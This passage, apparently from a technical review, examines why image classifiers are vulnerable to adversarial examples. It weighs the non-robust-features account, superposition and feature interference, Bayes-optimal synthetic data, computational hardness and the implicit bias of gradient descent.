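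Nakkiran's other example had no fragile features. He made CIFAR-sized images that were entirely black or entirely white, with slight pixel noise, and gave 10% of them the wrong label. A simple linear classifier can tell the two kinds apart even if an attacker shifts every pixel by up to 0.9. But he trained a deep network on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones, and a shift of 0.01 then changed its classification of almost every test image. The network had still been robust after one pass through the data. Overfitting to wrong labels was therefore enough to cause the fragility, as Tanay and Griffin's account would predict.

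Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had never claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful features. Their thesis is that some would remain even if bugs were fixed. They also saw support for their view that attacks transfer because different networks learn the same non-robust features. Of the five network designs they had trained on the fixed relabelled set, those that learned most from it were also fooled most often by the original network's adversarial examples. Nakkiran's perturbations, which neither transfer nor help a new network to learn, fit the same trend. The evidence is suggestive, but any similarity to the original ResNet-50 could make a design both learn more from the set and be fooled more often.

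### Problems with the definition

Nakkiran called Ilyas's definition of a non-robust feature vacuous. The definition lets a feature be any function, so for every robust feature there is another that agrees with it on all images that occur but gives the opposite output on images very close to them. Every data set, including the black and white squares, therefore has useful non-robust features under this definition.

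Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, constructed a similar case by adding a useful, robust feature to a useless, fragile one. The sum meets the definition of a useful, non-robust feature, although the fragile part has no relation to the class.

Ilyas and colleagues accept that their definition allows such combinations, but argue that the fixed relabelling experiment excludes them as an explanation. An attack on Goh's combined feature would reverse only the useless part. A new network would then learn to link the useless part with the target class and the robust part with the wrong class. The first link would not help on ordinary images and the second would mislead the network, so it would do badly on the test set. The experiment therefore supports the claim that the part of the image the attack changes predicts the class, which is stronger than what the definition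 expresses.

### Other training objectives

If non-robust features are properties of the images, networks trained for other purposes might use them too. Li and colleagues tested this with three training methods that do not need labels. In contrastive learning, a network learns to give similar internal descriptions to altered versions of the same picture. In masked image modelling, it fills in missing patches, and in diffusion training, it removes added noise.

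They built robust and non-robust training sets by Ilyas's feature-matching method, trained networks on each set with each method, and then fitted a linear classifier to the networks' internal descriptions. They report accuracy as a fraction of what the same method achieves with natural images. The table gives the results for Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes.

| Training method | Robust-feature set | Non-robust set |
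|---|---|---|
| Supervised, with labels | 0.880 | 0.645 |
| Contrastive | 0.775 | 0.074 |
| Diffusion | 0.861 | 0.141 |

On CIFAR-10, the non-robust set scored 0.433 under contrastive learning, compared with 0.791 for the robust set. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one training method and not truly useful.

This conclusion relies on a different meaning of "useful". For Ilyas's team, a feature is useful if it correlates with the class, whether or not a particular training method would find it. Each image in the non-robust set shows one thing but has the label of another, and only a faint pattern connects it with that label. Training without labels does little to make a network represent that pattern, and contrastive learning deliberately trains the network to ignore small changes in colour and position. The linear classifier can then fail because the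 network's internal representation has lost the pattern, even though the pattern predicts the class.

The same study contains evidence that other training methods pick up non-robust features of their own. When Li's team built a CIFAR-10 set by attacking a contrastive network, contrastive learning on that set reached 60.02% accuracy, but supervised learning reached only 18.71%. On the set from a diffusion network, diffusion training reached 31.08% and supervised training reached 14.07%.

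Attacks also transferred poorly between networks trained by different methods, even when the networks had the same design, but transferred well between supervised networks with different designs. Some of this gap came from how Li's team set up the attacks. Their default contrastive attack lowered classification accuracy from 78.51% to 70.31%. When they removed the random image alterations, an extra network layer and most of the contrastive loss, accuracy fell to 33.20%. An attack aimed directly at the classification loss lowered accuracy to 0.78%.

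This test therefore contradicted a strong version of the account, in which the images alone determine which fragile patterns a network uses. Engstrom and colleagues had already said they were not claiming that every network would learn these patterns. The results do not contradict the weaker claim that networks trained with labels learn many of the same fragile and predictive patterns.

Li's team also trained networks with different methods on a dataset of robust features taken from a supervised network. Under AutoAttack at 4/255, robust accuracy was only 3.52% with supervised training and 0.23% with contrastive learning. Evidently, a feature that is robust in one network is not always robust in another that learns it from the same pictures.

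### Tests from 2024 to 2026

Newer studies have extended the account more than they have tested it against rivals. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) applies the relabelling experiment to medical images, where a specialist would see an unchanged scan with the wrong diagnosis. It concludes that useful, non-robust features are common there too. However, the study used random target classes, so leaked robust features could have contributed to the accuracy, as they did for CIFAR-10. Repeating the experiment with fixed targets would remove most of this doubt.

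*On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) compared the directions of the perturbations with the principal components of the training images, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the images vary along them. The perturbations lay mostly outside the directions with the highest variance, and the individual components that contributed most were in the middle of the order. This is what Ilyas's model with normal distributions would suggest, but it also fits Tanay and Griffin's account. The study could not confirm that the perturbations use non-robust features, because it was unclear whether the components involved are highly predictive of the class.

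According to *Natural Jammers* (2026), non-robust features can also mislead standard networks on unaltered photographs. Ilyas's definition allows this because it only requires a feature to be right on average. The checkerboard in the earlier example points to the wrong class on 5% of images. The study identifies ordinary test images on which robust networks do better than standard ones, but this is weak evidence by itself because any two imperfect classifiers will disagree on some images. The study also offers what it describes as causal evidence for a specific mechanism.

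*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) builds on Nakkiran's point and separates adversarial examples that use non-robust features from those that are bugs. The question then becomes how many are of each kind, rather than whether adversarial examples in general are features or bugs.

### A tally of the evidence

In 2023, the AI safety researcher Stephen Casper compared the "bug" and "feature" views overall by judging how well each explained seven pieces of evidence.

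| Exhibit | Casper's verdict |
|---|---|
| Methods that make networks more robust also tend to make them easier to interpret, and the reverse | Inconclusive |
| Adversarial examples transfer between networks | Inconclusive |
| Adversarial training lowers clean accuracy | Inconclusive |
| Networks learn from relabelled adversarial examples | Strong evidence for features |
| Nakkiran's perturbations do not transfer | Neither view is fully right, but somewhat favours features |
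| Small artificial networks that pack in more features are more fragile | Moderate evidence for features |
| A mathematical approximation of very wide networks finds useful patterns that people cannot interpret | Weak evidence for features |

His headline answer was "Definitively, they are features", but in the text he concludes more cautiously that the truth lies in between, mostly on the side of features.

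The three inconclusive verdicts are sound, because both views can explain the evidence. Transfer, for example, could come from shared features or from similar networks making similar mistakes. The verdict on Nakkiran's perturbations is more doubtful. Casper reasoned that bugs matter less because an attacker needs an extra term in the loss to find them. The need for that term shows that ordinary attacks usually find features, but it does not show that bugs are rare, and Nakkiran called them abundant.

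Casper's verdict on superposition, in which a network's features share neurons, drew the most criticism. He assumed narrow layers need more superposition, so deep, narrow networks should be more fragile than shallow, wide ones. He cited a 2022 study that found the opposite and counted it as evidence that adversarial examples are features. Xander Davies replied that he saw no reason for the assumption if both networks learn the same features with the same number of neurons. Casper answered that a thin layer must carry more information per neuron. Davies also thought superposition in small networks made it plausible that adversarial examples are both very common and bugs.

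Casper had also objected that multiplying a network's weights by a constant could change the measure of superposition without changing the network's answers. A commenter noted that this was impossible in the networks of the original study, because the same weights encoded and decoded the features. Casper accepted the correction.

The dispute over depth and width is another case of the Duhem-Quine problem. The 2022 result counts against the superposition explanation only if narrow layers contain more superposition, and nobody in the exchange cited a measurement of this. Without that result, Casper's case for features rests mainly on the relabelling experiment.

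### What the relabelled images rule out

The fixed relabelling experiment comes close to ruling out the view that standard attacks exploit only noise in a network's weights. In Schmidt's Gaussian model, for example, a perturbation along a classifier's noisy weights also moves the image slightly along the true difference between the classes, so a new classifier might learn something useful under random relabelling. Under fixed relabelling, a new linear classifier should learn to give the wrong answer, because with a budget of 1/4 the true difference keeps at least about three quarters of its size and is paired with the wrong label. In Ilyas's experiment on CIFAR-10, however, networks gave the right answer far more often than the shifted one. This result also counts against Tanay and Griffin's suggestion that deep networks are fragile because they overfit, at least as a complete explanation.

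Both causes could still contribute. The experiment would work even if only part of each perturbation predicted the class, and it does not measure how large that part is. A perturbation could be mostly noise, and a new network trained on 50,000 such images might still learn the small predictive part because only that part recurs. The robust-feature set succeeded only partially, so other causes may also be involved.

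The predictive signal may also come from the way a network represents features. Gorton and Lewis argue that adversarial perturbations activate combinations of useful features that interfere with one another because they share neurons. A new network could learn from such combinations, since their components are real signs of the class. Gorton and Lewis offered this explanation six years after the experiment, so it accommodates a known result. It implies the same outcome as Ilyas's account, so relabelling cannot decide between them. A more direct comparison would measure whether the faint patterns in perturbations towards a class occur more often in untouched photographs of that class than in those of other classes. They must if Ilyas's account is right, while interference between features could produce patterns that no photograph contains.

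## Features that share neurons

A network can represent more features than it has neurons, which is called superposition, but the features then interfere with one another. A feature here is a property of the input, such as fur or a curved edge, that the network represents as a direction in the space of its neurons' outputs. Two neurons have room for only two directions at right angles, so a third feature must overlap with at least one of the others.

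### Three features in two dimensions

Suppose a layer with two neurons stores three features in directions 120° apart, each of length 1. The overlap between any two directions, given by their dot product, is −1/2. To read out feature 1, the network takes the dot product of the layer's outputs with direction 1, which gives

x₁ − x₂/2 − x₃/2

where x₁, x₂ and x₃ are the true values of the features. If only feature 2 is present, with a value of 1, this readout is −1/2, and a ReLU correctly turns it into zero. But an attacker who raises x₁ by 0.1 and lowers x₂ and x₃ by 0.1 raises the readout by 0.2, twice as much as if each feature had its own neuron.

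With more features, the overlaps are smaller but more numerous. If 100 features are spread evenly over 20 dimensions, the typical overlap is about 0.2. Ordinary inputs activate only a few features at once, so the interference stays small, and the network can learn a negative bias that cancels most of it. An attacker targeting one feature can shift each of the other 99 by 0.05, up or down depending on the sign of its overlap with the target. This adds about 99 × 0.05 × 0.2, or 0.99, to the target's readout, almost as much as if the feature were present.

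This is Goodfellow's εmn sum with overlaps in place of weights. It also suggests that training produces so many small, exploitable weights as a side effect of storing extra features. Elhage, Hume and colleagues point out in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) that the weakness may remain even with unlimited training data, because superposition can still be the best way to represent features that rarely occur together. In Schmidt's Gaussian model, by contrast, enough data makes the classifier robust.

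### Tighter packing in small networks

Elhage's team tested the idea on a small network that compresses a list of feature values x and then tries to rebuild it:

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Here W is a matrix of weights with one row for each of the m hidden units, and b is a list of biases. The team controlled superposition through sparsity, the probability that a feature is zero. The network represents more features when they are sparser. The attacker could change the input by up to a tenth of its average length. Gradient attacks often failed on very sparse inputs because nearly all the ReLUs output zero, a form of gradient masking. The team therefore calculated the attacks directly from the weights.

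Vulnerability, measured by the damage to the network's performance, more than tripled as superposition formed. It closely followed the number of features per dimension, which the team estimated as ‖W‖²/m, where ‖W‖² is the sum of the squared weights and m is the number of dimensions. Each learned feature has a direction of length about 1, so ‖W‖² approximates the number of features. When Gorton and Lewis repeated the experiment with 100 features and 20 hidden units, the correlation between vulnerability and features per dimension was about 0.99.

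This correlation is less surprising given how the features overlap. For n features spread evenly in m dimensions, the largest shift that a fixed ℓ2 budget can cause in one readout, before the ReLU, is proportional to √(n/m). The squared error therefore grows with n/m, the number of features per dimension.

Gorton and Lewis also used a more general attack, which adds a little noise to avoid masking and then takes one gradient step. They trained 30 networks at different sparsity levels. Vulnerability again rose with superposition, except for a dip where the features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions. They suspect that the arrangement of the features matters as well as their number.

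In these experiments, sparser data lead the network to represent more features as well as to pack them more tightly, so an attacker might succeed simply because there are more features to exploit. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) helps to answer this objection. In its artificial task, each input value is evidence for one class, and the correct answer is the class with the most evidence. The researchers could therefore check whether an attack had changed the correct answer. The table shows the robust accuracy of networks that compress this evidence into two or five dimensions.

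| Size of the narrow layer | One class per dimension | Two classes per dimension | Three classes per dimension | Four classes per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| Five dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

Experiments confirmed the prediction that superposition makes small networks vulnerable. With eight classes in two dimensions, robust accuracy was 11.1%. With ten classes in five dimensions, it was 87.2%, so the number of classes alone cannot explain the vulnerability. When the network had one dimension for every class, 1,000 attempts failed to find a perturbation that changed the network's answer without also changing the correct answer.

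Casper's objection about rescaled weights applies to most real networks, though not to Elhage's. Researchers who study those real networks therefore need a measure other than features per dimension.

### What adversarial training does to superposition

If superposition causes vulnerability, adversarial training should reduce superposition. Elhage's team found that it did in a brief trial, but eliminating superposition required attacks as large as 80% of the input vector's length. Gorton and Lewis trained their small networks on an equal mix of clean and attacked inputs, after which the networks represented fewer features per dimension at a given sparsity. The networks were also often more robust than expected from their remaining superposition, so the amount of superposition does not fully explain their robustness.

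Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, examined which features adversarial training removes. The data had 30 strong features, multiplied by 6, and 70 weak ones, multiplied by 0.2. Adversarial training removed exactly the 70 weak features at every sparsity level tested. Standard training kept all 100 features at the two highest levels. Elimadi treats the weak features as the non-robust features of Ilyas's account and concludes that superposition falls because the network has fewer features to store.

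The design made this result very likely. At 90% sparsity, the attacker's budget was about 0.9 (a rough calculation from the published settings), while a weak feature never exceeded 0.2. The attacker could therefore erase or fake any weak feature. Even a network with a separate neuron for each feature would benefit from ignoring the weak ones, so the drop in superposition could be a side effect of robust training rather than the source of the robustness.

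Nobody knows the full list of features in a real network, so researchers estimate them with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that approximates a layer's outputs by combining a few directions from a long learned list. Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders on versions of ResNet18, an ImageNet classifier, that other researchers had adversarially trained with ℓ2 budgets of 0, 1, 3 and 5. With the same number of directions allowed per image, the autoencoders reconstructed the layer outputs of the more robust networks more accurately. Gorton and Lewis interpret this as a sign of less superposition, because features that overlap more are harder for an autoencoder to separate.

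They could think of no other change that would make reconstruction easier, but one is plausible. A robust network ignores much of an image's fine detail, so its outputs may vary in fewer ways and be easier to compress, whether or not its features overlap. Compressing the same outputs with principal components, which are always at right angles, would help test this. If the robust networks' outputs were also easier to compress that way, the autoencoder result would be weaker evidence of reduced overlap. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, likewise describes this measure's confounds as untested.

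An independent team obtained a different result with another measure. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, also trained sparse autoencoders, but counted the "effective features" in a layer as

F = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ)

where pᵢ is direction i's share of the total activation. Four equally active directions give F = 4. If one of the four accounts for 97% of the activation and the others for 1% each, F is about 1.2. Dividing F by the number of neurons gives their measure of superposition.

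Bereska's team adversarially trained several kinds of network on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10. The number of effective features rose to as much as twice its original value on tasks with two classes, but fell by up to 60% on tasks with ten. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, it fell by up to half in the early layers but rose up to fourfold in the late ones. Wider networks tended to gain features and narrower ones to lose them. The team concludes that adversarial training adds features when a network has spare capacity and removes them when it does not.

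This contradicts the prediction that adversarial training always reduces superposition. A defender of the account can reply that F measures how evenly a network uses its directions, not how much they overlap or how easily an attacker can exploit the overlap. ImageNet is also a much harder task than CIFAR-10, so Gorton and Lewis's networks may have had no spare capacity. Both replies came after the result and need to be tested separately. The evidence so far partly supports the prediction.

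### More active features under attack

Gorton and Lewis also predicted that attacked images would activate more features than clean ones, since an attack works by nudging many features that overlap with its target. They counted the active autoencoder directions for 100,000 images in each condition.

| Layer of ResNet18 | Clean images | One-step attack | Many-step attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 36.0 | 46.2 | 40.4 |
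| Stage 1 | 32.9 | 42.4 | 42.1 |
| Stage 2 | 61.6 | 67.6 | 75.9 |
| Stage 3 | 72.8 | 75.0 | 101.5 |
| Stage 4 (last) | 126.0 | 128.1 | 351.4 |

In the last stage, the many-step attack activated 2.8 times as many features as clean images did. An error in the plotting code made the first version of the paper's graph exaggerate the difference between clean and attacked images. Gorton and Lewis corrected the error on 15 September 2025, and the numbers in the table match the corrected graph.

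The effect was in the predicted direction, but the one-step attack raised the number of active features in the last stage by less than 2%. If that attack fooled this network, as it fools many standard ones, an attack can succeed without activating many extra features there. The many-step attack may also have pushed the images well past the decision boundary, where the autoencoder had to encode unfamiliar outputs. Stopping each attack as soon as the network's answer changed would show how much of the increase is necessary for the attack to succeed.

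Stevinson's team checked whether autoencoders trained on ordinary images lose the adversarial signal in attacked ones. They passed a CLIP network's activations on attacked images through the autoencoders, one layer at a time. Between 89% and 99% of the attacked images still fooled the network, so the autoencoders preserved most of the adversarial signal.

### Six explanations and one risky prediction

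Gorton and Lewis list six known facts that superposition could explain:

- Adversarial examples exist in essentially all neural networks.
- The perturbations look like noise.
- They transfer between networks.
- Adversarial training is expensive and lowers clean accuracy.
- Robust networks are easier to interpret.
- Networks can learn the correct classes from relabelled adversarial examples.

Other researchers had reported all six findings by 2019, so these explanations accommodate known results. Elhage's team had already suggested in 2022 that superposition could predict that attacks transfer and that robust networks are less accurate and easier to interpret, but these facts were also well known by then. The reduction in superposition after adversarial training was more of a prediction, although Elhage's team had already found it in a brief trial on small networks.

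The riskiest prediction was that autoencoders would reconstruct robust networks better. Gorton and Lewis argue that their hypothesis deserves credit for this prediction even if someone later finds another explanation for the result. They appeal to the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that a theory gains support by surviving tests it could have failed. The hypothesis does deserve some credit, since the prediction could have failed. But robustness was already known to be linked to interpretability, so a tool for interpreting networks was likely to work better on robust ones.

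They concede that they cannot vary superposition directly in a real network. They can make ResNet18 more robust and check whether superposition decreases, but they cannot reduce superposition and check whether the network becomes more robust. Their evidence therefore cannot show how much of a real network's vulnerability comes from superposition.

### Deep, narrow networks

Casper argued that superposition should make deep, narrow networks more fragile. The dispute over this claim depends on results in *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (2022), for which Huang, Lu and colleagues adversarially trained more than 1,200 networks. They found that, for the same amount of computation, deep and narrow networks were more robust than shallow and wide ones. Robustness peaked at a depth-to-width ratio of about 7 to 3, with depth counted in blocks of layers and width as a multiple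 of a basic number of channels. It fell rapidly in even narrower networks.

The rapid fall fits the superposition account if narrow layers have to pack features more tightly. Another of Huang's results fits less well. For a given total width, the most robust networks tended to be relatively narrow in the last of their three stages, but a network that needs a separate direction for each feature should do badly when that stage is narrow. Earlier findings on depth and width also conflict, as Huang's team notes, and at least one study found no clear relationship with robustness.

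None of this tests the account directly. All of Huang's networks had adversarial training, so the comparison shows which designs benefit most from that training, not which are most fragile without it. The team also did not measure superposition. A deeper network may compute features in stages and so need fewer in each layer, in which case its narrower layers would not have more features per neuron. To settle the dispute, researchers would have to measure superposition in networks of different shapes trained without adversarial examples, and then attack them.

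### Reducing the overlap in image classifiers

Stevinson's team came closest to varying superposition in a real classifier. They trained vision transformers, which process an image as a grid of patches, and compressed the final internal description into a chosen number of dimensions just before the network scored the classes. Each class has a direction in this narrow layer, so the overlaps can be measured directly from the weights. The table shows results for the ten classes of CIFAR-10, under an attack with a quarter of the usual budget.

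| Dimensions before the class scores | Average overlap between classes | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ℓ∞ budget 2/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.23 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

Cutting the average overlap between class directions to a fifth barely changed robust accuracy. The network with the most overlap kept 20% of its correct answers under attack, compared with 15% for the network with the least. Stevinson and colleagues use these figures to argue that the vulnerability is not just a result of reduced capacity. The figures also show that this overlap is not the main reason these networks are fragile. The prediction that removing superposition removes vulnerability held in the artificial task but failed for this layer of a real classifier. A defender of the prediction can reply that features still overlap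 in the earlier layers, where nobody controlled the overlap.

The structure of the attacks did change with the overlap. An attack that turned a truck into a car also raised or lowered the scores of unrelated classes, and the overlaps between class directions predicted these changes. The correlation between the predicted and actual changes was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten. Part of this trend is geometric, because an attack on a two-dimensional layer can move the scores in only a few directions.

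One of the team's results on the artificial task calls for similar caution. Successful attacks closely matched the direction the team had calculated from the overlaps, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match. But these networks were linear, and the calculated direction is the gradient of the difference between two class scores. A gradient attack should find roughly that direction in any linear network, with or without superposition.

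Their experiment on transfer is more informative. They trained networks from different random starting points and varied the correlations between input values in the training data. With no correlation, the networks arranged their features differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred between them. Correlating the inputs in pairs raised this to 33%. When the correlations linked all the classes, the networks learned nearly the same arrangement and 98% of attacks transferred. Researchers already knew that attacks transfer, but this experiment varied a proposed cause and changed the transfer rate. The result also fits Ilyas's account, in which networks trained on similar data learn similar fragile features.

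The work on vision transformers suggests an experiment that might distinguish the two accounts. Weight decay tends to confine a network's internal descriptions to fewer dimensions. Stevinson's team expects this to increase interference and therefore vulnerability, whereas Tanay and Griffin expect penalties on large weights to make networks more robust. When Stevinson's team increased weight decay, the effective number of dimensions fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation between overlaps and attack structure rose from 0.14 to 0.79. These are changes in structure, but a test of the two accounts would need to compare robust accuracy, since that is where they disagree.

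The account remains untested in language models. Bereska's team measured effective features in Pythia-70M, a small language model, but did not attack it. Stevinson and colleagues conjecture that the mechanism persists in large models because the number of useful concepts grows with the space available to store them. They claim that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, but not that it is necessary.

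## Robust classifiers that training fails to find

If a network is fragile because its features share neurons, a network with better-arranged features might be robust. In that case the fault lies in the learner. If the fault lies in the data, even the best possible classifier would be fragile. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, list four possible reasons why all known classifiers are vulnerable:

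- No robust classifier exists.
- One exists, but finding it takes too much training data.
- The data are sufficient, but finding it takes too much computation.
- Researchers have not yet found the right training method.

It is hard to tell from photographs whether a fragile network poorly approximates a robust ideal classifier or closely approximates a fragile one, because nobody knows the best possible classifier for photographs. Researchers can avoid this problem by generating the images themselves, so that they know how probable every image is in each of two equally common classes. The most accurate classifier, called the Bayes-optimal classifier, then picks the class in which the image is more probable. Researchers can attack both this classifier and a network trained on the same images, and compare the results.

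### Realistic images with a known best classifier

Richardson and Weiss (2020), in *A Bayes-Optimal View on Adversarial Examples*, built 15 data sets of this kind. Twelve contain faces, based on a photo collection called CelebA, and three contain pairs of MNIST digits. For each class, such as smiling faces, they fitted a model that covers the data manifold with many flat patches. It generates an image as

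x = Az + μ + η

where μ is the centre of a patch, z is a short list of random numbers (ten for faces, six for digits), A turns those numbers into changes along the patch, and η is a little noise in every pixel. Richardson and Weiss then drew new training and test images from the fitted models. The images are slightly blurry but recognisable. The optimal classifier labelled nearly 100% of them correctly.

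The optimal classifier's robustness depends on the noise. If the noise is equally small in every patch of both classes, and images spread equally widely along their patches, the classifier comes to choose the class with the nearest patch as the noise shrinks. A perturbation of length r changes the distance to any patch by at most r. If patches from different classes are at least a distance s apart, no perturbation shorter than s/2 can change the classifier's choice, however many pixels the image has.

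Unequal noise can make the optimal classifier fragile. Suppose two classes have the same average in some direction, but one has a standard deviation of 0.01 and the other 0.5. The second class is more probable at distances beyond 0.028 from the average, so a tiny shift in that direction changes the best answer for a typical image of the first class.

Richardson and Weiss made a symmetric version of each data set, with noise of 0.01 in every patch, and an asymmetric version, which added a component with noise of 0.5 to each class. Changing the optimal classifier's answer about whether a face was male or female took an average ℓ2 perturbation of 3.3 on the symmetric data but only 0.9 on the asymmetric data. On these face images, perturbations are almost invisible below about 1.5 and visibly change the face at around 3.

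### Networks that miss the robust solution

Richardson and Weiss trained a convolutional network and two support vector machines (SVMs) on the symmetric data. An SVM is trained to find the boundary that leaves the widest gap between the classes. The linear SVM has a flat boundary, and the RBF SVM has a curved one built from bell-shaped functions centred on training images. The table gives the average ℓ2 length of the successful attacks on five of the data sets.

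| Task | Optimal classifier | Convolutional network | Linear SVM | RBF SVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling or not | 3.14 | 0.86 | 0.58 | 2.23 |
| Eyeglasses or not | 3.89 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 2.39 |
| Heavy makeup or not | 3.07 | 0.83 | 0.39 | 2.36 |
| Digit 0 or 6 | 2.98 | 1.84 | 1.09 | 2.69 |
| Digit 4 or 5 | 3.16 | 2.22 | 1.02 | 2.83 |

In all 15 tasks, the convolutional network scored at least 98% on clean images but was more fragile than the optimal classifier. The gap in robustness was much larger for faces than for digits. Wider and deeper networks were no more robust, and neither were networks trained on up to a million images. Over the range tested, the fragility is therefore unlikely to be caused by too little data or too small a model. Adversarial training produced a robust network at only one of its settings, and that network was significantly less accurate than the optimal classifier.

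The same failure occurred on a much simpler task, in which each class consisted of noisy copies of a single face, with 49,152 values per image. The best boundary is a flat surface halfway between the two faces, but the convolutional network learned a fragile one.

The evidence that RBF machines found a robust solution is weaker. After an attack with no size limit, they still classified 4% to 26% of images correctly, compared with at most 2% for the other classifiers. Surviving such an attack is one of Athalye's warning signs of gradient masking. The averages in the table also leave out failed attacks. Richardson and Weiss repeated some of the tests with a stronger attack and found similar perturbation lengths, which reduces the concern. The RBF machines were also less accurate on faces, averaging 95% on clean images. These problems do not affect the result for convolutional networks, because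 masking cannot create successful attacks.

These experiments refute the claim that any accurate classifier of high-dimensional, realistic images must be fragile, but they don't refute Ilyas's account. The linear machine classified every face correctly, but perturbations of about 0.5 made it misclassify them, so the images must contain fragile patterns that predict the class. The optimal classifier is just as accurate without being fragile. Ilyas's account explains why a network can use fragile patterns, but not why training leads it to use them when a robust alternative is equally accurate.

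### How closely the synthetic images resemble photographs

Richardson and Weiss compared the synthetic faces with real ones by training networks on the symmetric data and testing them on real CelebA photographs. These networks were on average about five percentage points less accurate than networks trained on real photographs. For smiling, accuracy fell from 89.5% to 85.6%. The synthetic images therefore preserve most of what a network needs to recognise these attributes.

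The synthetic datasets differ from photographs in two ways that matter for robustness. Their classes are almost perfectly separable, while networks trained on real photographs scored between 86% and 98% on the same five tasks. Richardson and Weiss also chose to make the noise equal. If real images have very unequal variation, the optimal classifier for them could be fragile, as it was on the asymmetric data. The experiment proves that training can miss a robust classifier, but not that one exists for photographs.

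On real CelebA images and on ten pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, fooling the RBF machines again required larger perturbations than fooling the convolutional networks. But on CIFAR-10 the RBF machines' clean accuracy was 7% lower on average. Since the best classifier for these images is unknown, the comparison cannot show how much of the networks' fragility was avoidable.

### Computational hardness

One reason for missing a robust classifier could be that finding it takes too much computation. Bubeck and colleagues studied learners that use only averages over the data, with a small error in each average. Gradient descent is a learner of this kind. They proved that there are classification tasks with d input values for which all of the following hold:

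- Ordinary learning is easy, with data and computation that grow only as a power of d.
- A similar amount of data is enough to identify a classifier that withstands large perturbations, if computation is unlimited.
- Any learner that relies on averages needs exponentially many of them to withstand even small perturbations.

They also found evidence that a shortage of data is not the general explanation. If a robust classifier exists, a learner with unlimited computation can test every candidate and discard those that fail on attacked examples. The number of examples it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. In Schmidt's Gaussian model, which has about 2^d candidates, roughly d examples are enough.

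*Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results* (Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan, 2019) describes a related task that Bubeck's team built with Lee. The task shows where the difficulty comes from. Every input is a string of zeros and ones. In one class, the first digit is 0 and the rest come from a pseudorandom generator, a program whose output no efficient test can distinguish from random digits. In the other class, the first digit is 1 and the rest are truly random.

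A classifier can solve this task by reading the first digit, but an attacker can change that digit. The classifier must then tell pseudorandom digits from random ones, which is infeasible without the generator's secret key. A classifier that has the key is efficient and robust, but no efficient learner can find it. In the original version, an efficient classifier could tolerate only a small, fixed number of changed digits. Degwekar's team used error-correcting codes to build a task whose robust classifier tolerates changes to an eighth of the digits.

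These tasks show what is possible, but we can infer little about photographs from them. Degwekar and colleagues proved that any task of this kind could be used to build encryption. They would be very surprised if ordinary image classification could be used that way, so they suggest that efficient methods for learning robust image classifiers exist but nobody has discovered them yet.

Their definition of hardness requires a single efficient attacker to reduce every efficient learner to almost random guessing. CIFAR-10 at the usual budget does not meet it, because the best network keeps 75.28% accuracy where guessing would give 10%. Robustness could still be hard in a milder sense. Bartoldson's estimate that matching people would take 10³⁰ operations would put robustness out of practical reach without making CIFAR-10 useful for encryption. But a prediction that robustness takes "more computation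 than anyone has used" is too vague to be proved wrong, so the milder account remains untested.

### Gradient descent and small weights

Gradient descent may also favour fragile networks even when robust ones would be no harder to compute. Many settings of a network's weights usually fit the training data, and the training method determines which one the network ends up with. Researchers call a method's tendency to reach some of these settings rather than others its implicit bias.

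For a two-layer ReLU network f with the usual logistic loss, earlier work had identified the preference. Once the network classifies every training example correctly, its weights keep growing, but their proportions settle towards a stationary point of this problem:

minimise ‖θ‖² subject to yᵢf(xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training example

Here θ contains all the weights and biases, and yᵢ is +1 or −1. Training therefore tends to reach a given score with small weights. The result assumes infinitely small training steps, an idealisation called gradient flow.

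A simple example shows why small weights can be dangerous. Suppose the data form 100 tight clusters, 50 in each class. Their centres μ₁, …, μ₁₀₀ have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, so any two are 1.41 apart. One possible network has a neuron for each cluster:

f(x) = Σ yⱼ max(0, 2μⱼ·x − 1)

At a cluster's centre, that cluster's neuron outputs 1, while every other neuron receives an input of −1 and outputs 0. A perturbation shorter than 0.5 cannot switch off the correct neuron or switch on any other, so the network is robust.

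A second network gives the same outputs at the centres:

g(x) = Σ yⱼ max(0, μⱼ·x)

This network halves the first-layer weights and needs no biases, so it does better on the criterion that training favours. But all the other neurons now sit exactly at their thresholds. An attacker who moves the input slightly more than 0.02 towards each of the 50 centres of the opposite class switches on 50 wrong neurons, which together outweigh the correct one. The whole perturbation has a length of only 0.02 × √50, or about 0.14. As in Goodfellow's explanation, many small changes add up, but here each change is towards a cluster centre rather than in a single pixel.

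The example is adapted from Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*. They proved that when the training examples are nearly at right angles to one another, every stationary point of the problem is fragile, even though a robust network exists. The theorem's two main limits are that it covers only attacks on the training examples and that it restricts how many of them attain the smallest margin.

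*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) extended the result to clustered data and new test inputs. If there are k clusters with centres of length 1, and each class has a fair share of them, a perturbation of length about 1/√k, ignoring constants, changes almost all of the trained network's answers. Another two-layer network withstands perturbations of length up to 1/8. The theorem holds for any number of neurons and any starting weights, as long as training reaches a low loss, so a network can be as large as Bubeck and Sellke's law requires and still be fragile.

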